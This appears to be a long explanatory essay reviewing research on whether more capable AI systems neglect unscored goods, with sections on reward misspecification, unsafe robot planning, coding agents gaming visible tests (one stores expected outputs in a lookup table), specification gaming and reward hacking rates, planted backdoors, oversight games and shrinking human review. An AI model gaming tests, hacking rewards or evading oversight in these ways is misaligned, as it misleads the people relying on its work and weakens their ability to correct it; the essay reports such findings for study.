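The more AI systems damage goods that their objectives leave out, the more growth has to make up for. Researchers can test for this damage by giving a system a score to pursue and separately measuring something else its principal wants, such as a plan that hurts nobody or a program that works in ordinary use. They can then repeat the test with more capable systems to see whether the unscored good improves, stays the same or gets worse.

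"More capable" covers several changes here, and they don't all have the same effect. Some researchers compare models of different sizes, measured by their number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Others keep the size fixed and give the system further training, more time to reason or finer control over its actions.

### Early results in both directions

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic examined whether making a model behave better also makes it less able. They asked people to choose between pairs of answers and trained a "preference model" to predict the choices. They then trained assistants to give answers that the preference model rated highly. Small assistants showed a severe "alignment tax", a drop in performance across a wide range of ability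 tests. Assistants with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before this training when the prompt contained no worked examples, and equally well when it contained some.

In the same experiments, preference models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Testers found it far easier to get harmful answers from assistants trained only to be helpful. Training on both goals produced assistants that were helpful and much less harmful, and larger preference models were better at judging both at once. Size therefore made it easier to protect a goal that developers had included in training, but the experiments give no reason to think that size alone would have protected one they had left out.

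Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, reports a similar reversal in models that had not yet received this kind of training. In one family of eight models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, scores on a truthfulness test fell as scores on a reasoning test rose. In larger models from several families, both scores rose together. The size at which the conflict ended varied from 120 million to 7 billion parameters, and some families trained on carefully selected data never showed it. But the paper is a single-author preprint with only a few models in most families, and any two scores that change steadily with size will be strongly correlated. The results suggest that training choices affect the conflict, but they don't establish a general law.

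Simulations support the worry that more capable AI creates new tradeoffs. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxy objectives in four settings: road traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing and a video game. As the agents' networks grew, their scores on the true objective fell under five of the nine proxies.

In one traffic setting, an agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. People want short journeys, but the proxy is average speed. Smaller agents let the car merge, which slows the other traffic slightly. Larger agents stop it on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway keep their speed and the average rises, but the people in the stopped car can't continue their journey. Under four of the proxies, behaviour changed suddenly, so tests of slightly smaller agents would have shown little sign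 of the change.

Pan and colleagues also varied how finely an agent could adjust a car's acceleration. With finer control, the proxy score stayed roughly flat, but the agents did worse at what people wanted. Anyone who watched only the proxy would have missed this decline.

The kind of error in the proxy seems to have mattered. Four proxies included the right goods but gave them the wrong weights, and true performance fell as agents grew under only one of these. The other five measured something different or left out part of the goal, and true performance fell under four of them. This fits the earlier result that a roughly correct proxy often does less harm than an incomplete one, although nine cases is a small sample. In the video game, however, longer training under one of the proxies with the wrong weights first raised true performance and then lowered it, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's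 recommendation platform.

These agents were small networks trained from scratch on a single task, and nothing in their training indicated that commuters dislike being stuck on a ramp. Language models are trained on a lot of text about what people like and dislike, so they might avoid such mistakes.

### When planning improves faster than caution

In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use this knowledge when they plan a robot's actions. Their benchmark, DESPITE, has 12,279 tasks based on collections of household chores, hospital injury records and a database of social norms. In one task, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving it on the table or shutting it in a drawer would achieve the goal. The description mentions the child, but the model has to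 work out which plan is dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues gave 23 models the 1,044 tasks that a panel of seven models had found hardest, and checked the plans with a program that follows fixed rules. They measured three things:

- *Feasibility*, F, is the share of tasks in which the plan achieves the goal.
- *Safety*, S, is the share in which it achieves the goal without causing any danger.
- *Safety intention*, SI, is the share in which the plan avoids danger, whether or not it would work. To measure this, the program lets every action go ahead, even one that would be impossible at that point, and then looks for harm.

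The 18 open models, which anyone can download, had between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters. Their feasibility scores ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 percent, but their safety intention scores ranged only from 38 to 57 percent. On average, a model ten times larger scored 26.8 points higher on feasibility and 4.5 points higher on safety intention.

For all 23 models, the three measures fit a simple relation closely:

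S ≈ F × SI

A model's success at planning is roughly independent of its success at avoiding danger, so a model that manages each half the time will produce a plan that is both workable and safe about a quarter of the time. By the same relation, a model produces a workable but dangerous plan in about F × (1 − SI) of tasks. The last two columns of the table come from these formulas.

| Model | F | SI | Succeeds safely | Succeeds dangerously |
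|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5% | 41.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.5% | 52.0% | 27.3% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, reasoning | 99.3% | 56.7% | 56.3% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.6% | 71.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5, highest reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 18.5% |

The smallest model causes little danger because its plans hardly ever work. The Llama model with over 100 times as many parameters completes far more tasks, both safely and dangerously. Most of the increase in safe completions comes from better planning. If the larger model's safety intention had stayed at 41.4 percent, it would still have completed 21.7 percent of tasks safely. Once a model can plan almost any task, dangerous completions become rarer only if its safety intention rises.

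Three proprietary reasoning models did much better on that measure than the open ones. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning effort reached 81.4 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.7 percent and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 71.6 percent. Neither reasoning nor secret training methods can fully explain the gap, because the open reasoning models stayed below 57 percent, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, two proprietary models that Zhang and colleagues ran without reasoning. Turning on reasoning in DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp raised its feasibility by 47.8 points and its safety intention by about 10, but doing so in two Qwen models made their planning worse.

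If the trend among the open models held, matching GPT-5's safety intention through size alone would take about 200,000 trillion parameters, more than 100,000 times as many as the largest model on the list has. Zhang and colleagues think the training method probably distinguishes the best models, but the developers' reports don't contain enough detail to identify it.

In most of these tasks, the safe plan is only slightly longer. A typical plan takes about five actions, and the safe version needs one more. The models therefore mostly failed to notice a good rather than sacrificing it for a higher score, and a principal who mentioned the danger might get a safe plan with little extra work. The goods they overlooked were often outside the immediate task. On the full benchmark, at least one of the seven panel models produced an unsafe plan in 74.1 percent of the tasks that endangered surrounding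 objects or the environment, compared with 65.2 percent of those that endangered people. The models also found breaches of privacy and social norms harder to recognize than physical hazards, even though the tasks involving them were easier to plan.

Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to each of 50 tasks. None of the additions affected the danger. GPT-5-mini still planned almost perfectly, but its safety intention score fell by 24.4 points. The mathematics of option sets doesn't predict this drop, because none of the new actions offered a higher score. The longer list may have distracted the model from the hazard.

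These figures describe models available in November 2025, and newer ones may be more careful. The tasks are also harder than average by design, so a robot doing ordinary chores should face fewer dangers. But the models received a written description of every relevant fact, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

### Hidden tests and longer programs

Software makes it easier to see whether an agent is working towards the measure or the goal behind it. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked coding agents to write 30 programs, from a reader for a simple data format to an entire operating-system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests that checked features one at a time. A second, hidden set checked whether the features worked together. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables and group some rows separately, while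 a hidden test might do both in one query. The specification already required everything in the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues measured

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

All the models came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. Stronger models passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller. But the gap grew with program length. Its 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

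An optimist can cite these results as evidence that a better model delivers more of what its owner wanted, including things the visible tests left out. A pessimist can answer that people will use better models to write longer programs, which have larger gaps and more code than anyone has time to review. The two trends are compatible because the first compares models and the second compares tasks. How owners fare over time depends on whether models improve faster than assignments grow. Zhao and colleagues report each trend separately, so their data can't be used to predict which will have the larger effect.

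Neither trend is precise. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, which is a crude guide to how well a model can build an operating system. The coding agent Claude Code, running the then-recent Claude Opus 4.6, still had average gaps of 43 to 48 points.

The gap also combines two problems: gaming the visible tests and being unable to write a better program. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so its gap was close to the share of hidden tests it failed, whatever the reason. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, each feature worked by itself but not with the others, as in a database that passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Stronger models' smaller gaps therefore mainly show that they are better programmers. That benefits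 the owner, but it doesn't show that they are less willing to exploit a test.

One agent did find an exploit when asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. It stored the expected results of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers. This passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. This is an example of what Yudkowsky called "more options, more problems", because the search procedure still had the better program available and rejected it only because the table scored higher on the visible tests, which were a proxy for compiler quality.

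Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings widened it. Zhao and colleagues also tried adding visible tests that combined features. This reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task. They suggest that better tests help an agent that can do the work but lacks the right feedback, and may do harm when the work is too hard for it.

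### What reasoning training rewards

Developers have made language models much better at mathematics and coding by training them to reason at length before they answer. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass an automatic check. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) examines whether this training also teaches models specification gaming, another name for reward hacking.

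Researchers built eight settings in which a model could score well by unwanted means. In one, a customer-service model must send every customer a link for rating its work, but it can protect its rating by leaving the link out when the customer is angry. In another, the model must summarize several files, one of which is empty, and an invented summary passes because the grading program checks only the format of the answers. In a third, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

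The researchers compared four pairs of models, each with one model from before reinforcement learning for reasoning and one from after. In every pair, the later model gamed its specification more often, by 32 to 170 percent. The smallest increase came from a pair whose earlier model had already learned from other models' written reasoning. Without that pair, the range starts at 56 percent. These are relative increases, so a 100 percent rise could mean going from 5 to 10 percent of attempts or from 30 to 60 percent. The average rise was 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent elsewhere, perhaps because much of this training uses coding problems.

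Part of the increase came from ability alone, because before reasoning training some models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to game them. This is a small example of new reach, since a model must be able to complete a data-entry job before it can fake part of it.

Giving a model more time to reason affected gaming less than reasoning training did. All six models compared gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped for three of them. Two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning. Almost all models gamed less when told not to use a particular exploit, though developers will seldom know every exploit in advance.

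Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained smaller models directly on flawed rewards in simple text-based grid worlds. Each world has a reward the model can observe and a hidden one that reflects what the designer wants. Training raised the observed reward but did not improve the hidden one, and sometimes lowered it. This pattern held for models from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Çağatan and Zhao think the models were already good enough to find a rewarding routine early, and then never explored enough to discover the safe one.

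The prompts didn't explain the purpose of each world, so some failures may reflect confusion rather than gaming. In a boat race, telling one untrained model to complete laps, as the designer wanted, raised its hidden reward from −9 to 22. But a reasoning model scored 48 without being told. Apparent safety could also be accidental. In another world, the same reasoning model earned a high hidden reward by letting itself be switched off, because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect.

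On a different benchmark, two highly capable models took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data and analysing logs. Every job could be done honestly, but the models could also take shortcuts, such as copying answers from a file left for the grader or faking an intermediate result. The table shows some of the results.

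| Model | Task success | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded almost equally often, but o3 used an exploit in 11.8 percent of cases and Opus 4.5 in none. Capability alone therefore doesn't determine how often a model cheats. The two DeepSeek models started from the same base model, and the one trained mainly by reinforcement learning cheated far more, which is consistent with the findings of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. They also found the lowest rates in Claude models, though they tested older versions, whose rates were above zero. According to Thaman, the newer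 Claude models were also trained with reinforcement learning, alongside other training for safety and helpfulness. If so, reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce a model that cheats on tasks like these.

The zeros call for some caution because each model attempted only 40 separate jobs and 35 chains of linked tasks. Thaman puts the upper limit for the two Claude models at 1.3 percent, but that calculation treats each step of a job as a separate observation, and steps in the same job are probably alike. The monitoring rules could also miss a new kind of exploit.

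The harder tasks offered the same shortcuts but required more honest work, typically 23 tool uses instead of 12. The exploit rate rose in all 13 models, although the rises in the two newer Claude models were too small to be statistically significant individually. A model gains little by cheating when honest work easily earns a full score, but it gains more as the work gets harder. A more capable model can do more tasks honestly, but its users may then give it harder ones, just as they may give a better coding agent longer programs.

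Thaman also made the shortcuts harder to use by adding stricter checks and reducing access to the grader's files. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. In this case, removing options protected an omitted good with little loss of task success, because the models could do the work without the shortcuts.

### Trends that differ from risk to risk

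These results disagree, as is typical of the larger literature. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) sorted earlier findings by the kind of risk and by whether that risk grew or shrank in larger models. The table gives examples from that review.

| Risk | Worse in larger models | Better in larger models | Little or no trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users bypassing safety training | Fewer examples of bad behaviour in a prompt are enough | Harder for testers to provoke after training on human feedback | No link with size within families of 7 to 70 billion parameters |
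| Harmful training data | More easily corrupted | – | Fragile, with no reported size trend |
| Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear | More sycophantic | – | Common across assistants |
| Untruthfulness | Largest untuned models least truthful | Confidence matches accuracy better | Accuracy rises but honesty doesn't |
| Deception | Pretending to share the trainers' aims appears in some larger models | Less deception escapes a lie detector | – |
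| Reward hacking | More exploitation of flawed objectives | A 6.9-billion model over-optimized less than a 1-billion one | Weak link with size |
| Loss of ability from alignment training | – | Becomes a gain at 13 and 52 billion parameters | One language test shows no link with size |

The table shows no single trend, and even one row can contain opposite results. The entries also come from different methods, and most compare only two to five model sizes within one family. They support the claim that alignment isn't a single quantity more strongly than they support a prediction about any one trend.

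Canale then measured how much effort it takes to correct a given fault as models grow. If N is the size of the model, the effort is

B = a × N<sup>α</sup>

where a and α are constants for each fault and method of correction. If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than the model, so safety takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows with size. If α is above 1, it takes a growing share.

In one family of text-sorting models, a model ten times larger needed about four times as much computing power to bring the success rate of attacks below 10 percent (α = 0.60). In a second family, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size would multiply the effort needed to correct false answers by 0.9 (α = −0.05) and risky stated preferences by 3 (α = 0.48). For sycophancy, α was 0.89, but the measurement was too uncertain to show whether it was below 1.

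These figures extend Bai and colleagues' finding that alignment can reduce performance less in larger models. Canale warns that they come from small open models and simple tests, and makes no claim about today's leading assistants. The estimates for false answers and risky preferences also moved gradually towards 1 among the largest models tested, so a trend fitted to all the sizes may be too optimistic.

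Canale also planted a backdoor in the models, a hidden fault that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to remove the fault. Safety training that didn't use the trigger left the fault in place at four of the five model sizes. So correction may take relatively less effort as models grow, but only for faults already identified.

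### Whether the results carry over to real use

Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial settings. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025 and rated how well each test measured what it claimed to measure. They judged reward hacking "weakly plausible" as a source of loss of control, which is a rating of the evidence rather than an estimate of how likely the harm is. None of the studies scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous behaviour realistically enough.

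The rating for reward hacking is based on two studies, which found that models could progress, though rarely, from simple gaming to tampering directly with their rewards, even after standard countermeasures. The studies didn't establish that this would happen under natural conditions. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results, so the evidence may look stronger than it is. But the systems in the review are a generation old, and weak evidence about them doesn't rule out greater danger from more capable ones.

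## Oversight and human attention

Records of real use show what has happened to one omitted good, human oversight, which means that people check what an AI system does and can correct or stop it. Oversight is probably the clearest candidate for an exposed variable, because for a long time machines could do very little without a person at each step.

### How checking becomes optional

A programmer who uses a tool that suggests the next line of code has to read the suggestion before accepting it. The check takes little extra time, because the work can't continue without it. A manager who counts only finished features gets this oversight without needing to ask for it.

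A coding agent can work without anyone reading its output as it goes. Checking is now a separate step that someone has to make time for, and the owner can skip it and still receive working software.

Skipping review becomes more tempting as agents get faster. If a change takes an hour to write and 15 minutes to review, skipping the review cuts the total from 75 minutes to 60, so output rises by a quarter. If an agent writes the change in 5 minutes, skipping the review cuts the total from 20 minutes to 5, so output quadruples. The review takes as long and catches the same faults in both cases, but it reduces output far more when the agent is fast.

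Most reviews also find nothing serious. If one change in fifty has a bad fault, someone who skips a review will miss nothing serious 49 times out of 50, and each time reviewing will look less necessary. Meanwhile, people may become worse at reviewing. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Bodkin and his co-authors expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to follow.

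In the earlier examples, an agent gave up something valuable that its goal left out. Here people often give it up themselves, because their employers also judge them by output. An agent that did exactly what its users wanted would not prevent this.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the code.

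*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers with at least three active months wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

The table shows how review changed. The last two columns are approximate because they apply the shares to 100 pull requests before the mandate and 310 afterwards.

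| Type of review | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Automated AI review (may overlap with the others) | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

Reviews with comments at the company rose by two thirds, but pull requests that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled per reviewer. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. Some people who approved without comment may have read the code carefully, so the share of reviews with comments probably understates how much attentive review took place.

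Careful review didn't get faster. Before output rose sharply, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a substantive human review took at least about 63 hours from first edit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept up with the higher output by sending fewer of its changes through substantive human review.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers opened more bug fixes, but their new features increased by about as much. The company may have dropped only reviews that weren't catching much. Or the damage may take longer to appear, or take a form these measures miss, such as code that is hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on its developers' use of the tools.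 Its chosen target, merged pull requests, measured the gain in output but not the change in review.

Reviewers at the company still scrutinized AI-written code. AI-written pull requests received about 9 percent more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and were equally likely to get a human review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) similarly reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it covers drew more comments on average than those written by people, although projects merged them faster. The shortage of attention seems to affect all code awaiting review, whether AI or a person wrote it.

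Open-source AI projects show the same pattern. Bodkin and colleagues compared early 2024 with late 2025 to mid-2026 in the repositories of 224 organizations. Human reviewers still looked at about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. But comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46 percent of their earlier level on those pull requests, and to 36 percent on ones with signs of AI use. Reviewers gave the least attention to 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk. The share of these accounts' pull requests reviewed by a human fell from about half to under 30 percent, or to about 40 percent when counting only projects active throughout.

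The median regular contributor in these projects submitted 183 percent more code at the end than at the start. If total output grew by a similar amount, reviewers wrote between zero and 30 percent more comments than before, but they had far more code to cover.

### What people approve

Coding agents can also ask for permission while they work. Claude Code asked before each action, unless users told it not to, until August 2026, when Anthropic made an automated check the default on most plans. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code work without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions.

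Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping. More experienced users interrupted it in about 9 percent of turns. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks that need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections.

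On Anthropic's wider service for developers, people were involved to some degree in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. These figures come from Claude's own classifications, which tended to overstate human involvement. Approving each step is impractical when a task has hundreds of them, so people may give the least oversight to the work that is hardest to check afterwards. The agent also initiates some oversight. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

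Dropping step-by-step approval may not weaken oversight much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of whole plans. People are evidently able to say no, but they rarely do when asked to approve one harmless command after another.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the researchers were measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. Requiring approval did little to ensure that testers noticed the danger, so a minimum requirement for oversight has to apply to something closer to attention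 than clicking a button.

Oversight can also become harder because the AI itself changes. In September 2026, OpenAI said the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

### AI as a source of oversight

The same experiment gives optimists some of their best evidence. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers had approved. It missed only 6 that the testers had refused, so adding human approval would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone.

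This is a case of decoupling, since users get more protection while giving less attention. The testers let through 86 percent of the dangerous commands and the automated check let through 11 percent, so agents could attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more got past the check than got past the testers.

Anthropic was testing its own product, though, and had a commercial reason to want people to trust it. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and might have been more careful with code they cared about. In a commentary, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that asking people for constant approval doesn't work. But he points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have gone ahead, and calls for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

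Developers also use AI to help them review code. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent used it to understand a pull request or guide their review. Between 39 and 46 percent used it to draft comments that they then handled themselves, and between 13 and 23 percent let it write comments autonomously. Someone who would have skimmed an unfamiliar change may read it properly if AI explains it. Interviews suggested that developers turned to AI because they had too much to review, and the survey doesn't show that AI review eliminates this problem.

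Better oversight of AI systems also requires methods for correcting them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether AI can speed up this work as it already speeds up the development of new models. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a broader trial in which Claude looked for ways to correct ten faults in other models, including deception and sycophancy. For each fault, Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it and used the results to improve the next attempt.

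These methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, depending on the fault. The best also worked on tests Claude had not seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap on average, whereas proposals from six experienced human researchers closed 20 percent. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Anthropic therefore doesn't treat this as a direct comparison.

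In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying to correct a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet's best method closed 65 percent of the gap, close to the released version's 72 percent. If this result holds for other faults and larger differences in ability, developers would not need an overseer as capable as the system it corrects.

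The automated researchers also needed oversight. Another Claude model read about 1,600 records of their work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4 percent. Anthropic warns that such attempts may be less visible in later models' written reasoning.

Even a perfect score on these tests would only be a proxy for good behaviour. Claude had benchmarks for every fault it worked on, but some faults are too rare or too new to have benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the full report on the trial, that it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up progress towards aligned AI. Canale's backdoor experiment had a similar limit, because the correction was reliable only when researchers knew what triggered the fault.

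An automated overseer may also fall behind the systems it checks. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight. They then estimated how well trusted models could oversee stronger ones, either directly or through a chain in which each model checks a slightly stronger one. They measured the gap in general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games for each one lost. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate of oversight was 51.7 percent in a debate game and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent in the other three, and it fell further as the gap widened.

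In the debate game, more capable judges made better decisions, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In a game about hiding faults in code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. So how well oversight keeps up with more capable AI depends partly on how the check is designed. These games are simplified, and their percentages don't carry over to code review or other real work.

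### Attention as a scarce good

In a 1971 essay, the economist Herbert Simon argued that information uses up its recipients' attention, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. A reviewer with two hours a day can give 10 pull requests 12 minutes each. If 30 arrive, each gets 4 minutes, no matter how easy they were to write.

Simon also explained that a machine that processes information relieves this shortage only if it takes in more information that people would otherwise have received than it passes on to them. An AI reviewer that reads 500 lines and reports the one that needs a decision saves attention, but one that posts twenty doubtful remarks may use more than it saves. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers wrote about half of all comments on pull requests. In *Level Up!*, 89 percent of developers said they check whether AI comments are valid. AI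 review can still save time overall under these conditions, but counting the pull requests it covers won't show whether it does.

Sampling is another way to economize. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors choose a piece of an AI developer's research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, the developer has to pause releases that depend on it until they can. Suppose a share p of all pieces of work would fail. The chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

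1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If a quarter of the pieces of work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99 percent chance of finding a failure. If 5 percent would fail, it takes 90. The number of audits needn't grow with output, even if the developer goes from producing a thousand pieces of work to a million. But the audits can reveal only a widespread loss of understanding, and will probably miss a single dangerous change. No developer has yet tried them, and one competing with rivals might resist a rule that makes it stop.

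The discussion so far has treated attention as something people use to produce safe software, and machines can partly replace it for that purpose. People also value their attention for its own sake, because it determines what fills their days. If an AI watches a film on someone's behalf, that person isn't entertained. Systems designed to hold attention can use it up while scoring better on their own measure of success, as in the earlier example of the recommender.

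*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev et al., 2025) reports a field experiment that tested for such a tradeoff. A browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, and their own posts and comments became less toxic. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic content arouses curiosity, and that engaging content doesn't necessarily make people better off.

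With the content available at the time, these platforms couldn't reduce toxicity by this method without losing some engagement. That tradeoff may not be permanent, because the experiment only hid content, and a better recommender might find harmless posts that people enjoy just as much. Whether a platform would look for them depends partly on its rivals, since competition for audiences may reward systems that mislead people.

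### Does checking keep up with output?

Optimists and pessimists can both cite the figures from He and colleagues. People commented on more pull requests than before, and AI reviewed most of the rest, but the share with a human comment fell by nearly half. To decide between the two views, we would need to know whether more faults got past all the checks combined.

Suppose a human review with comments catches half of all faults and a silent approval catches none. Suppose also that AI-written changes contain faults as often as earlier changes did, and that an automated review catches the same share of faults whether or not a person also reviews the change. We can then calculate what share of faults the automated reviewers would have to catch to keep the company as well protected as before.

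| What has to stay at its old level | Share of faults automated review must catch |
|---|---|
| Undetected faults per pull request | 15% |
| Total undetected faults | 90% |

If the automated reviewers catch 50 percent of faults, for example, the average pull request is safer than before the mandate, but more faults get through in total because there are 3.1 times as many pull requests. A more capable writing agent reduces the share of faults the reviewers have to catch. If it halved the share of changes with a fault, catching 58 percent would keep the total from rising. Larger assignments could raise that share again, since the gap between visible and hidden tests in *SpecBench* grew with the length of the program.

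The right standard depends on the harm. A company with three times as many features can reasonably accept three times as many minor bugs, if it can fix them quickly. But if a single fault could do irreversible damage, the total number of faults matters, just as small yearly risks of catastrophe add up in the growth models.

He and colleagues don't report what share of faults the company's automated reviewers caught. A company could measure that share by planting known faults in a sample of changes, much like the dangerous command planted in the permission experiment, and repeating the test as output grows. On the optimistic view, the share caught will rise fast enough to make up for the extra output, even if people read less of the code. If it doesn't, the company is producing some of its extra software by accepting weaker oversight.

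## Electricity, emissions and the natural environment

The environment is useful for comparing the two views because both effects can be measured in the same physical units. Better engineering reduces the electricity an AI uses per answer, while wider use increases the number of answers.

### Energy per task and total energy

Google has published an unusually complete measurement of the first effect. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports how much electricity the company's machines used to answer prompts in its Gemini assistant. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about as much as nine seconds of television. A year earlier it used about 8 Wh, 33 times as much.

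This count includes cooling and machines kept idle in case demand jumps, but not the training of models, external networks or users' own devices. Counting little more than the active AI chips, as earlier studies did, would have given 0.10 Wh. Emissions per prompt fell even further, by a factor of 44, but that figure includes reductions credited to Google's purchases of clean energy.

In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, finds a similar trend across the industry. It says energy use per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. If AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 4 billion kilowatt-hours, a year. That is under 1 percent of what data centres use now.

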